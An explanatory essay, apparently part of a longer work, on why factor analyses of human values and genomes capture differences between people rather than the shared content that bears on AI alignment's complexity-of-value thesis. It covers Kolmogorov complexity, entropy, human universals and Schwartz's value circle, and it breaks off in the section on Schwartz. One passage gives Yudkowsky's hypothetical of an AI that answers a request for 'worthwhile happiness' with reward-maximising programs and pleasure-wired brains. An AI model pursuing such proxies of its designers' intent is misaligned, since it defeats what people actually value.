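# Differences between people and the information content of human values

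## What factor analysis measures and what "complex values" means

Human values are the things people care about and judge the world by, such as safety, freedom, their children's welfare and a good reputation. Psychologists study them by asking thousands of people to rate what matters in their lives, then summarising the answers with between two and ten dimensions. Shalom Schwartz's survey, the best known, sorts values into ten kinds and arranges these along two axes. By contrast, some people in AI alignment, the study of how to build artificial intelligence that does what people would want, have long argued that human values contain a great deal of information, and that anyone who reduces them to a few rules for a machine will leave out something that matters.

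The two claims seem incompatible. If two numbers are enough to place a person on the map of human values, it is hard to see how those values could contain a great deal of information.

The psychologists' numbers can be reconciled with the alignment argument because they describe how people differ, while the alignment argument is about everything an AI would have to get right, including whatever all people have in common. A population that differs in two respects could agree on a million others, so finding few differences is mathematically consistent with human values being complex. It doesn't show that they are complex, though, because such a population could also agree on only three.

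### The complexity-of-value thesis

The shortest statement of the alignment argument is *Complexity of value*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, which defines it as the thesis that human values "have high Kolmogorov complexity". The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it, so the thesis is that no short program outputs what people want. A million zeros in a row have very low complexity, since a single line of code prints them. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits because, as *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) shows, there are far fewer short programs than possible records.

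The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a longer statement of the thesis, with a proviso, in a 2016 version of his article *Complexity of value*. He supposes that someone tries to write an AI that will do right things "without further looking at humans", so it can't get advice from them after it is finished. Yudkowsky holds that such an AI's preferences would have to contain a large amount of data. He summarizes the thesis as "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". When a reader asked what "meta" meant, in the comments on the same text on the website Arbital, the reply was that a meta solution adds a level of indirection. For example, an AI might learn human values from labelled examples and ask about the ambiguous cases, or it might model what its user means. The thesis allows for a short program of that kind, although Yudkowsky adds that nobody currently knows one.

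The idea that human values are complex gets most of its intuitive appeal from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, just distribution, freedom, adventure and good reputation. These do not obviously reduce to one another. A weak optimiser of happiness might give people a little more freedom because that makes them a little happier, but a very powerful one would have better ways to produce happiness and no reason to keep the freedom. People mostly agree in valuing the things on the list, and Frankena did not compile it to tell one person from another.

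Yudkowsky breaks the thesis into three propositions. The first is that values consist of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. In his illustration, a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a perfect simulation. Each correction the programmer makes contains something the earlier ones did not imply. The second proposition is that attempts to compress these facts into one elegant principle, such as Bentham's pleasure, fail. The third is that value is fragile, so an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. The LessWrong wiki compares this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does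 not reach somebody 90 per cent similar to your friend.

Yudkowsky supports the second proposition with a counting argument. Most strings of 1,000 bytes have no description much shorter than themselves, so an attempt to reduce any given string will probably fail. At most one string in 2^c has a program c bits shorter than the string (Grünwald and Vitányi), so fewer than one in 10^24 can be shortened by ten bytes, or 80 bits. (The article gives "1 in 1024", which would fit a saving of ten bits, so an exponent is probably missing.) But this argument applies to strings picked at random, and nobody picked human values at random from the set of all strings. Bentham claimed that they are an unusual case. The counting argument can therefore provide only a starting estimate, before any evidence is considered, and Yudkowsky concedes that no central demonstration rules out every proposal to reduce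 human values to something simple.

Yudkowsky allows that a tiny program might, in principle, pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories until one produced a species like ours. Human values would then be simple by the strict definition of Kolmogorov complexity. He sets this case aside because the computation would be impossibly large and would create and discard a hundred billion thinking species along the way. In practice, then, the thesis concerns short programs that somebody could find and could feasibly run without committing an atrocity.

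### The factor model

Psychologists first used factor analysis on scores from mental tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and psychologists hoped to trace this pattern to a few underlying abilities that no single test measures directly. Researchers can apply the same method to a survey of values.

Suppose the survey has p questions, so that one person's answers form a list x of p numbers. In the notation of Shalabh, in *Factor Analysis*, a set of lecture notes from IIT Kanpur, the model is

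x = μ + Λf + ε

Here μ is the average profile, the population's mean answer to each of the p questions. The list f holds the person's scores on m factors, where m is much smaller than p. The p-by-m table Λ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly the answer to each question depends on each factor. The term ε is the part of the person's answers that the average and the factors don't account for. Only f and ε vary from person to person.

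If a factor that one might label "tradition" has a loading of 2 on the question about religious observance and −1 on the question about adventure, then somebody one unit above average on the factor will answer the first question two points above its average and the second one point below its average. The two averages are the entries of μ for those questions.

Nobody observes the factors, so analysts have to work out the loadings from the covariances. The covariance of two questions is the average, over people, of the product of their deviations from the two means. It is positive when those who score above average on one question tend to do so on the other. *The Common Factor Model*, the slides of a university psychology course, has the derivation step by step. Subtract μ from both sides, which gives x − μ = Λf + ε. Multiply each side by its own transpose, which produces a table of all pairwise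 products, and average over the population. The model assumes that factors and leftovers are uncorrelated, so the cross terms average out to zero. If the factors are also uncorrelated with one another and have variance one, what remains is

Σ = ΛΛ′ + Ψ

where Σ is the table of covariances and Ψ holds the variances of the leftovers. The average profile went out in the first step and never comes back. In the words of the slides, the means "are not restricted by the model": any μ whatever is compatible with any set of loadings. Shalabh's account of estimation has the same split. The loadings come from the deviations, and the best estimate of μ is simply the sample average, whatever the loadings turn out to be.

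Adding the same list of numbers c to each person's answers doesn't change the factors, because the average becomes μ + c and (x + c) − (μ + c) = x − μ. Suppose three people rate two outcomes (1, 2), (3, 6) and (5, 10). The average is (3, 6) and the deviations are (−2, −4), (0, 0) and (2, 4). If everyone then rates the first outcome 50 points higher and the second 20 points lower, all three have changed their minds a great deal about both outcomes, and in the same way. The deviations are the same as before, so the covariances, loadings and scores don't change either.

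If every respondent gives the same answer to a question, the question has zero variance and its factor loadings are zero. Analysts often standardise the answers to each question first by dividing them by their standard deviation. Here that would mean dividing by zero, so in practice they would have to drop the question.

When a psychologist reports that five factors explain 60 per cent of the variance in a survey of values, the 60 per cent is a share of the spread around the average, not of what people value. The other 40 per cent is not necessarily noise. Shalabh points out that ε combines measurement error with whatever is specific to a single question, and that the two can't be separated with only one set of answers per person. The factors may therefore also miss some real differences between people.

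Psychologists have warned against a related mistake, which is to take the structure of differences between people for the structure within each person. *Person, Population, Mechanism* (2023) reviews the limited data on this, including work by Fisher and colleagues, who compared the two kinds of structure in six samples and found up to four times as much variance within individuals as within groups. Fear and avoidance always correlated positively between people, but the correlation within individuals ranged widely, and a few people tended to approach a situation more when they were afraid. How a person changes over time is a separate matter from the content people share, but a between-person method cannot be trusted to reveal either.

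### A thousand outcomes

A numerical example shows the difference between factors and information. Suppose people rate 1,000 outcomes, from a good night's sleep to the extinction of whales, on a 256-step scale centred on zero. Each rating takes 8 bits, so one person's ratings take 8,000 bits if written out in full. Suppose also that people differ on exactly one factor, with no variation left over, and that 8 bits are enough to record a person's score on it.

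Recording everyone's values requires the average profile, which is 1,000 numbers and takes up to 8,000 bits, and the loadings on the factor, one per outcome, which take up to 8,000 more. Each person then adds 8 bits. A thousand people therefore take at most 24,000 bits, compared with eight million for a plain list of their ratings. Nearly all of this saving comes from recording what people have in common once instead of repeating it for each person.

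| Part of the description | Size | Same for everyone? | Does it affect the factor result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average profile μ | up to 8,000 bits | yes | no |
| Loadings Λ | up to 8,000 bits | yes | yes |
| One person's score f | 8 bits | no | yes |

Now consider a second population with the same loadings and scores, but with μ set to zeros. On average, these people are indifferent to everything, including whales, and an AI built to serve them would need to know only the loadings and the scores. Factor analysis finds the same loadings and scores in both populations, with one factor explaining 100 per cent of the variance, so an analyst with only this output could not tell the two populations apart.

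Factor analysis also estimates the loadings, which are the same for everybody and can take as much information to specify as the average profile. The number of factors doesn't reflect this, because "one factor" means only that Λ has one column, however many numbers that column contains. The model compresses the table of covariances, which has 500,500 distinct entries for 1,000 questions. By Shalabh's count of parameters, a one-factor model still needs 2,000 numbers to replace them (1,000 loadings and 1,000 leftover variances, the latter all zero in this example).

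The table lists "up to" 8,000 bits for μ because the example doesn't specify how far the 1,000 averages follow a pattern. If everybody's ratings followed a rule such as "score each outcome by the pleasure it contains", and a short program could compute the pleasure, then describing μ would take no more bits than the program. If the averages followed no pattern, it would take the full 8,000.

### Keeping the average

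Subtracting the mean removes the part of the answers that people share. Analysing the raw answers instead would not reveal how large that part is, because a profile counts as one dimension however long it is.

The method to look at here is principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds the directions along which data vary most. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, worked out what happens when somebody skips the centring. Put all the answers in a table X with one row per person. This table is the sum of a centred table and a second one in which every row is the same average profile:

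X = X_centred + 1·x̄ᵀ

(x̄ is the average profile in the sample, and 1 is a column of ones that copies it into every row.) The second table has rank one, which means that a single direction describes it completely, so adding it can raise the number of directions in the data by at most one. Kim and You show that when the average is large compared with the spread, the first direction of the uncentred analysis lies close to the average profile, and its strength absorbs the effect of the mean. They also explain an old rule of thumb among practitioners that if you forgot to centre, you should compute one extra direction and throw away the first. *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) gives the same warning for a modern regression method, where the first component of uncentred data would mostly reflect the mean level instead of the variation around it.

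For the thousand outcomes, keeping the average raises the number of dimensions from one to two, and the length of the shared description goes from at most 8,000 bits to at most 16,000. With a million outcomes, there would still be two dimensions. If the average profile happened to be a multiple of the loadings, there would be only one, since both would lie along the same line. An uncentred analysis shows that people have something in common and how strongly they feel about it overall, but not how long a description the common part would need.

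The underlying problem is that a single dimension can hold any amount of information. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) demonstrates this with a formula that can reproduce any dataset by adjusting one number. Its examples include drawings of animals, small colour photographs and a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". The method writes all the data as one long string of binary digits and uses that string as the number. One worked example matches the one above: a thousand values at 8 bits each come to about 8,000 bits, or one number with some 2,400 decimal digits. The model has only one parameter, but the digits of that parameter contain all the information in the dataset.

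*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses a similar, classic example from statistical learning theory. The family of sine curves sin(αx) has one parameter but infinite VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexibly a family of models can fit data. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to flexibility, and an even less reliable guide to information content in bits.

The number of factors has little to do with the size of the things compared, as a recent study using psychological methods shows. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing* (2025) measured the values that 33 large language models express in free text, with each model given 21 prompts that steered it towards particular values. It found five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Large language models typically have billions of numerical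 weights. Five scores may be a fair summary of how the models' expressed values differ, but nobody could use them to rebuild a model, or even the part of it that produces the value-laden text.

### Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity

Information theory has two standard measures of information, and they come apart in the same place as the factors and the average profile. The older one is Claude Shannon's entropy. Let P be a probability distribution over possible objects x. Its entropy is

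H(P) = Σ P(x) · log₂(1/P(x))

which is, to within one bit, the average number of bits it takes to tell a listener which x has turned up when the listener already knows P. Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), applies to a single object and presupposes no listener who knows the distribution. Let x be a complete description of one person's values, then, and let P be the distribution of such descriptions across humanity.

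Grünwald and Vitányi prove that the two measures are related as follows, for any P that a computer can calculate:

H(P) ≤ average of K(x) ≤ H(P) + K(P) + a constant

The new term, K(P), is the length of the shortest program that computes the distribution. It does not directly depend on how large the individual probabilities are, as *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) notes. The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest programs for each x form a code, and Shannon proved that no code can have an average length below the entropy. *Algorithmic Information Theory (Interestingness Part 1)* (2025) derives the right-hand inequality by building a program for x from three parts. The first part writes down P, which takes K(P) bits. The second is a fixed routine that turns any distribution into an efficient code, and its length is the constant. The third is the codeword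 for x, which takes about log₂(1/P(x)) bits and averages out to the entropy.

Applied to people, the entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify a particular person, given full knowledge of what people are like in general. K(P) measures the information in that general knowledge, which includes the content people share.

Grünwald and Vitányi consider an apparent counterexample to the theorem, in which one very complex string has probability 1. The entropy is zero because the outcome is certain, yet the average Kolmogorov complexity is as large as the complexity of that string. The theorem still holds because K(P) is correspondingly large, since anyone who has the distribution can find the string by searching for the one with probability 1. The same reasoning applies to human values. If everyone alive had exactly the same values, the entropy of human values would be zero and a factor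 analysis would find no factors, however complex those values were. With two kinds of people, the entropy would be at most one bit, however long a description each kind needed.

Andrey Kolmogorov introduced the second measure with something like this distinction in mind. He thought Shannon's definition suited a stream of congratulatory telegrams, where the messages are many and much alike, but that it was less clear how to use it for "the quantity of information contained in a novel". A values survey treats people rather like the telegrams, as many similar cases to compare, while the alignment argument is about how much information human values themselves contain, which is closer to the question about the novel.

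In the example of the thousand outcomes, if all 256 possible scores on the factor are equally common, the entropy is 8 bits. K(P) can be anything up to roughly 16,000 bits, for the average profile plus the loadings. The theorem therefore places the average complexity of one person's values between 8 bits and about 16,008, although the true ceiling is nearer 8,000 because one can always list a person's 1,000 ratings. Knowing the number of factors does not narrow this range. K(P) slightly overstates what people share, because it includes the pattern of their differences as well as the content of their agreement.

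The dimensionality that surveys report differs from Kolmogorov complexity, for the reasons already given, and also from entropy. Converting dimensions to bits requires knowing how precisely each factor is recorded, which factor analysis does not specify. Two factors recorded to 8 bits each give at most 16 bits per person, while the same two recorded to 20 bits each give at most 40. Any real differences left over in ε add to that total, perhaps by a bit or two for every question asked.

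The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as an input. Grünwald and Vitányi show that when the distribution P is given, the average complexity of x falls to the entropy, up to a constant. So if people differ in few and coarse ways, describing one more person takes little extra information once you have a full description of people in general. An AI that is allowed to keep watching and questioning humans is in a related position. The amount of information its designers must supply is K(values | observations of humans), which could be small even if K(values) is huge. A short program that amounts to "find out what they want" might be enough, if anyone knew how to write it. Yudkowsky's proviso forbids any further look at humans, which makes the unconditional K(values) the relevant quantity. Someone who finds the complexity of value unthreatening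 may therefore accept the whole thesis and reject only the proviso.

### What the argument leaves open

Finding only a few factors therefore doesn't show that human values are simple, however good the survey is. By the inequality above, average complexity can never be lower than entropy, so if people differed in thousands of independent and finely graded ways, their values would have to be complex. A survey that finds only a handful of factors doesn't prove complexity in this particular way.

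The points above also don't show that values are complex. They hold whether a population's average profile is a thousand patternless numbers or the output of a single line of code. Someone who believes that all human value comes down to pleasure can therefore accept every point and keep that belief.

Direct measurement cannot fully settle whether human values are complex either, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. No program can take an arbitrary string and return its complexity, so researchers can only set upper bounds by finding shorter descriptions. A good short description of human values would refute the thesis, but repeated failure to find one only makes the thesis more plausible. Some writers have nonetheless estimated the size of human values indirectly. The answer also depends on which values should count. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can establish the thesis definitely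 without first settling on a theory of what makes something valuable, and the LessWrong wiki acknowledges that the morally relevant values could be a small, tractable subset of the ones people have.

Finding few factors may be weak evidence that values are simple, since complicated things have more parts that can differ and usually vary in more complicated ways. Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) argues that complex adaptations need many genes that work together, and that evolution has to assemble them one gene at a time. If gene B is useful only when gene A is present, selection will not favour B much until nearly everyone has A. A species' complex machinery therefore ends up nearly universal, and most of the remaining variation is in simpler things. If that is right, we should expect few differences between human minds whether or not their values are complex, which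 makes the evidence from few factors even weaker. However, the argument covers the brain's machinery in general and does not establish how much of it consists of values rather than, for example, eyesight or balance.

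## The human body and genome: few axes of difference, one common design

The human genome is a good first example for separating differences from shared content because biologists can read both, which nobody can yet do for a person's values.

Novembre, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Genes mirror geography within Europe*, analysed DNA from 3,192 Europeans. They used a chip to read each person's genome at 500,568 sites where a single letter varies between people. They removed low-quality sites, sites that largely duplicated their neighbours, and some of the people, including those whose grandparents came from more than one place. This left 197,146 sites in 1,387 people. They then ran a principal component analysis and plotted each person on the first two components.

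The plot looks like a map of Europe. The Iberian and Italian peninsulas are recognisable, and even the French-, German- and Italian-speaking Swiss separate from one another. After the team rotated the axes by 16 degrees, north–south position on the plot accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in latitude, and east–west position for 78 per cent in longitude. Using only the two components, the team could place half of the people within 310 kilometres of their reported origin and 90 per cent within 700 kilometres. These two figures exclude populations with six or fewer people in the sample.

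But the first component accounts for only 0.30 per cent of the genetic variation in the sample, and the second for 0.15 per cent. *The genetic structure of the Belgian population* (2018), which compared Belgians with five other populations of European ancestry, found a similar map on components that accounted for 0.76 and 0.35 per cent of the variation.

So little variance is enough to guess where somebody comes from because the information about geography is spread thinly over the genome. At any one site, people from different regions of Europe hardly differ. The average difference is 0.004 on a standard scale from 0 (no difference between populations) to 1 (the greatest possible). A single site is almost useless for guessing a person's origin, but slight tendencies at thousands of sites run along the same two directions and add up.

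Europeans differ in a great many ways, and the two components are just the directions along which the most differences line up. Together they account for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation. Much of the rest is variation between neighbours. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, cite estimates that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within groups, 8 per cent between tribes or nations of the same "race", and 7 per cent between "races". Novembre and colleagues warn that the direction and relative strength of the two components depend on where the samples come from.

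All this variation occupies a small part of the genome, which has roughly three billion letters. The final analysis used about one letter in 15,000. Any two people have the same letter at about 99.9 per cent of positions, by today's usual estimate. Tooby and Cosmides put the figure at over 99.99 per cent, before anyone had sequenced a whole human genome. The chip's designers picked sites that vary, so they had excluded nearly all the shared letters before the analysis subtracted any averages.

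We know that the DNA sequence people share is long because geneticists have sequenced it. The two components of genetic variation could have looked the same in a species whose genome was a tenth as long. The genetic case therefore shows that a two-dimensional map of people's differences can coexist with a vast amount of shared content, but it gives no reason by itself to expect the same of values.

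### Heritability and human nature

The psychologist David Buss made a similar distinction in *Evolutionary Biology and Personality Psychology* (1984), treating what human minds have in common and how they differ as separate questions. He pointed out that the study of personality had split between them. Personality theories mostly described a shared human nature. Psychoanalysis, for example, holds that everybody passes through the same stages in the same order. Personality research mostly measured differences, and some psychologists even defined the field as the study of how individuals differ.

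The standard genetic tools were suited only to studying differences. Behaviour geneticists estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between members of a population. Buss notes that having two legs has a heritability near zero. Almost everybody is born with two, and people with fewer have usually had an accident, so genetic differences explain almost none of the variation. Genes are still needed to build legs, but heritability does not measure that contribution.

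Buss also saw a difficulty for the idea of a common human nature. Dominance, aggression and extraversion are all moderately heritable, so people differ in aggression partly because their genes differ. Perhaps aggression is something only some people are built to do, rather than part of human nature.

Tooby and Cosmides answer that the machinery behind a trait can be universal even when its settings are heritable. If everybody has a complex mechanism for aggression, and genes vary only how much provocation triggers it, a twin study would find that aggression is heritable. The mechanism itself would have zero heritability, so the study would not detect it. They write that studies of differences "bypass entirely the question of what all humans have in common".

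This point about method is hard to dispute. Tooby and Cosmides also make a bolder claim about what researchers would find if they could look at everything. They hold that the characteristics in which people differ genetically are "an unrepresentative subset" of human characteristics, and that these differences are mostly differences of degree in components that everybody has. They base this claim on how sexual reproduction works.

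### The argument from recombination

A complex adaptation, such as an eye or a womb, is a set of parts that evolution has shaped to work together, and building one takes many genes. Tooby and Cosmides estimate that the human female reproductive system takes thousands. Sexual reproduction shuffles these genes, because each child gets a random half of each parent's. If some people carried the genes for one design of an organ and others carried the genes for a different design, their children would get a mix of both, and most would have neither design in working order. So many genes can reliably occur together only if nearly everyone carries all of them.

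Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* uses a simple calculation to show why the genes for a complex adaptation must be widespread. If an adaptation needs six genes, and each is independently present in one person in ten, the chance that somebody has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Selection can hardly favour the genes for an adaptation they so rarely produce. The more genes an adaptation needs, the more common each must be. If 99 per cent of people have each gene, 94 per cent have all the genes for a six-gene adaptation, but only 37 per cent have all the genes for one that needs a hundred.

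Men and women have different complex organs, but Tooby and Cosmides argue that everybody carries the genes for building both kinds, apart from a few on the Y chromosome, and that a single gene there acts as a switch that determines which kind develops. Recombination can't break up a single gene, so the switch can differ between people while everyone has the designs it selects between. Alligators don't even need a gene as the switch, because the temperature of the egg determines their sex.

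Tooby and Cosmides favour disease as the explanation for why human genes vary as much as they do. Parasites adapt to the proteins of their hosts, and a host with unusual proteins is harder to infect, so selection favours variety in proteins as long as the organs still work. They compare people to three houses with the same layout, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the other two, but a human visitor would find the same rooms in the same places in all three. Much of the heritable variation in personality would then be a side effect of defence against infection. This explanation is the most speculative part of their paper, and the argument from recombination doesn't depend on it.

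Differences in personality might fall along a few dimensions because one genetic change could affect many traits. Endorphins, for example, take part in many mental processes, so one mutation in an endorphin receptor could shift all of them at once. Someone analysing a questionnaire would see several traits rise and fall together and report a single factor. The number of factors would then reflect how many of these shared influences vary between people, however complex the processes they affect.

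If selection removes variation, it should remove the most from the features that mattered most to survival and reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides observe that people differ more in their preferred hat colour, or in their beliefs about gods and spirits, than in their desire to keep breathing or avoid pain. A survey of differences would therefore tend to find the traits that least affected our ancestors' reproduction. Those traits can still matter greatly to people, many of whom have died for their beliefs about gods.

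### From biology to AI

Yudkowsky's post brought the argument into writing on AI. He describes human variation as a "thin froth" above a deep pool of universality, and concludes that even Einstein's brain had almost the same design as a village idiot's. His examples of universal features come from the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of those so common that anthropologists don't bother to report them, such as telling stories, making promises, keeping secrets and becoming sexually jealous.

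Yudkowsky argues that we stop noticing whatever every mind we meet has in common. For example, Hollywood scriptwriters imagine AIs that stay calm until they are under enough stress, then get angry and make the standard human angry face. Intelligence doesn't require the anger or the face. If he is right, when people describe what they want to a machine, they are most likely to leave out the values they all share.

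Readers of *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* doubted that people's shared machinery gives them shared aims. One of them connected the post with coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The proposal works best if human desires overlap a great deal, and the commenter objected that people who all selfishly promote their own ends will often want incompatible things. For example, two people with identical appetites and only one loaf of bread may disagree only about who should eat it. One short description covers both people's values, which is the kind of sharing that matters for complexity, but no AI could satisfy them both.

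### Is the design really universal?

The philosopher David Buller argues in *Evolutionary Psychology* that if the argument from recombination were sound, no sexually reproducing species could contain genetically distinct types within one sex, but several do. Males of one marine crustacean, for example, come in three sizes. Large males guard harems inside sponges, small ones sneak past them, and medium ones imitate females to get in. All three have equal reproductive success, and biologists have identified the genes responsible.

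Buller adds that a difference of degree need not be trivial. Selection can favour both extremes of a quantity over the middle, and the two sexes began this way, with very large and very small reproductive cells. He also points out that if one gene can switch between male and female, other single genes might switch between other complex designs in people.

Tooby and Cosmides had already conceded that genetic switches were possible, but they expected switches to be rare, since an animal usually does better to choose its strategy after observing its surroundings than to have it fixed at conception. The dispute is therefore partly about how many switches there are. A switch also adds to the content people share, because everyone carries the instructions for both designs. A single bit is enough to record which design a given person has.

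The ruff, a wading bird, is a harder case. Each male is one of three types for life. "Independents" fight over small display courts, "satellites" display submissively beside independents and mate when the independents are distracted, and "faeders" look like females and mate by stealth. The types differ in a stretch of chromosome that contains about 100 genes. This stretch flipped about 3.8 million years ago and now almost never recombines with the ordinary version. Tooby and Cosmides, writing mainly about humans, had said that linkage among even 20 functionally interacting genes was "simply not observed—and not expected".

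The ruff fits their reasoning better than this suggests. The flipped stretch stays intact because it has escaped recombination, as their argument implies a rival design would have to. Loveland, Zemella and colleagues found in *A single gene orchestrates androgen variation underlying male mating morphs in ruffs* (2025) that much of the hormonal difference is due to one gene within that stretch. The gene makes an enzyme that converts testosterone into a weaker hormone, and in laboratory tests the faeder version of the enzyme was more than three times as efficient as the version in independents.

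Flanagan and Alonzo (2024), in *Supergenes are not necessary to explain the maintenance of complex alternative phenotypes*, tested whether distinct types need such a protected stretch of DNA. They simulated populations of about 1,000 animals for 12,000 generations. A male courted females if the small effects of between 8 and 64 sites in his genome added up to more than a threshold, and caring for eggs worked the same way. Under conditions that favoured variety, two types of male usually persisted in roughly equal numbers, and it made little difference whether the sites were close together or scattered across the genome.

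In this model, however, no site depends on any other, so every combination of variants produces a working male. The machinery for courtship is also assumed, and the genes determine only whether a male uses it. Tooby and Cosmides allow for this kind of variation. The simulation better supports the idea that a population can contain sharply distinct types that all share the same machinery.

The argument is also less strict than the word "universal" suggests. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that gene B can spread when only 20 per cent of the population has gene A, provided that B does no harm on its own. Selection for B is then five times weaker, which may not stop B from spreading. But if B needed five partners, each present in 20 per cent of people, selection would be about 3,000 times weaker. The argument is therefore strongest for the most intricate adaptations and weak for those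 with two or three parts.

### How much of the design is innate?

Even if people share one design, they might share only its broad features. Buller reports a later argument by Tooby and Cosmides that any page of *Gray's Anatomy* describes people from all over the world in precise detail, and that the same should be true of the mind. He replies that uniformity at the scale of hands and stomachs does not imply uniformity at the much finer scale of single mental mechanisms. Primates in general also have two eyes and two hands, so these features reveal little about anything that evolved only in humans.

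In Buller's view, genes supply a fairly small number of learning biases, and experience builds most of the specialised structures in an adult brain. For example, infants prefer to look at three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, but they don't prefer real faces to the blobs. The adult ability to recognise faces develops gradually from that crude start. If values develop in the same way, people might still share a great deal because they grow up with similar bodies and in similar families, but genes would encode only a small part of what they share.

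Tooby and Cosmides inferred a large amount of innate machinery partly from the early history of AI, when researchers found that even moving a few blocks around a table took elaborate built-in procedures. That evidence is now much weaker, because later systems learned to recognise objects and use language from large amounts of data, with far less built in. These systems still contain a great deal of information, but most of it came from the data.

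### Pity and learned values

One commenter on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* accepted that pity is a complex adaptation and that everyone has it, but objected that the amount people feel varies enormously and that psychopaths feel none. The unity of humankind then implies only that a person will feel some unknown amount of pity or none at all, which the commenter thought was no information.

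Tooby and Cosmides had discussed a similar case, in which two people have the same experiences with snakes but only one develops a phobia. Both may have the same mechanism with different thresholds, even though one appears to lack it. This explanation is consistent with a shared design, but the commenter is still right about prediction, because predicting whether a particular person would give up a holiday to help a stranger requires knowing that person's own setting.

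The shared part still carries some information. Somebody designing a mind from scratch would have to specify what triggers pity, whose suffering counts, how the feeling fades and what it moves people to do. Only then would a single number be enough to record how much pity a given person has.

A more serious limit is that the argument covers only what evolved. When a reader asked whether it also applied to ideas, someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that it "does not hold for human artifacts and human memes", because people can change many parts of a design at once. A legal code or a religion can be extremely intricate and still belong to a single society, since no process replaces a random half of it with half of another society's in every generation. Cultures can therefore differ in complex ways, and some people can hold complex values that others don't.

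Tooby and Cosmides expect only what they call innate psychology to be universal. Manifest psychology, the traits and behaviour that develop when innate mechanisms operate in particular circumstances, can vary widely. They contrast a child born in a Yanomamö village, who can expect a life of small-scale warfare, with one born in a !Kung band, who can expect relative peace. The same mechanisms might adjust to these different conditions and produce quite different adults.

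The values that adults report in a survey are manifest values. We have good reason to think that the evolved mechanisms behind them differ little in basic design between people, though switches may cause some differences, and that studies of how people differ would miss most of that design. But the biology does not settle how much of what adults value comes from those mechanisms and how much from their upbringing, or how long a description of either part would have to be.

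## Schwartz's value survey: two dimensions and a common ranking

Since 1988, Shalom Schwartz and his collaborators have asked people in more than 60 countries what guides their lives. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) describes the questionnaire in detail. Respondents see 56 values, such as "wealth", "honest" and "social order", each with a short explanation. They first pick out the values that matter most and least to them, then rate every value "as a guiding principle in my life" on a nine-point scale, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). A later version has 57 values and takes most people 10 to 20 minutes (Schwartz, 2021, *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*).

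Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that guide people across many situations, so thirst and a preference for blue ties do not count as values. He reasoned that such goals must serve individuals' biological needs, coordination between people, or the survival of groups. He derived ten types of value from these three requirements.

| Type | Goal | Examples from the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
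| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | authority, wealth |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | ambitious, capable |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | pleasure, enjoying life |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | daring, a varied life |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | freedom, curious |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | equality, protecting the environment |
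| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | helpful, honest |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | devout, humble |
| Conformity | Restraint, so as not to upset others or break norms | politeness, obedient |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | family security, social order |

### The circle

Schwartz expected some of these goals to conflict. People who pursue personal success often pass up chances to help others, and people who keep to inherited customs have less room to try new things. He predicted that the types would form a circle, with compatible types side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

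To test this, he correlated the ratings of the 56 values across the people in each sample. A computer program then used multidimensional scaling to place the values on a flat map, with values that had similar patterns of correlation close together. This technique differs from factor analysis but starts from the same correlations. Schwartz drew lines outwards from the centre to see whether each type had its own region. On a map that combined 36 samples, all ten did. The order around the circle is power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, conformity and security, which is next to power. Tradition lies behind conformity, further from the centre.

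Two oppositions summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz studied 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents in all, and found the first opposition in 96 samples and the second in 94. The order of the individual types varied more, and only ten samples had all of them in exactly the predicted order.

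The circle need not be divided into exactly ten values. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) compare it to the continuous circle of colours, which can be divided into any number of named colours. They divided the circle of values into 19, splitting security, for example, into personal and societal security, and tested the new division on 6,059 people in ten countries. The finer division helps to predict how people differ. In Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for societal security predicted the belief that immigration does harm, while concern for personal security did not. But the 19 values lie on the same circle as the ten, so a psychologist can report two dimensions, four groups, ten types or 19 values from the same data.

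### Where the average profile goes

One can think of each rating as the sum of three parts: the average rating people give that value, the person's general tendency to rate everything high or low, and a remainder specific to that person and that value. Researchers who draw the circle remove the first part and often the second.

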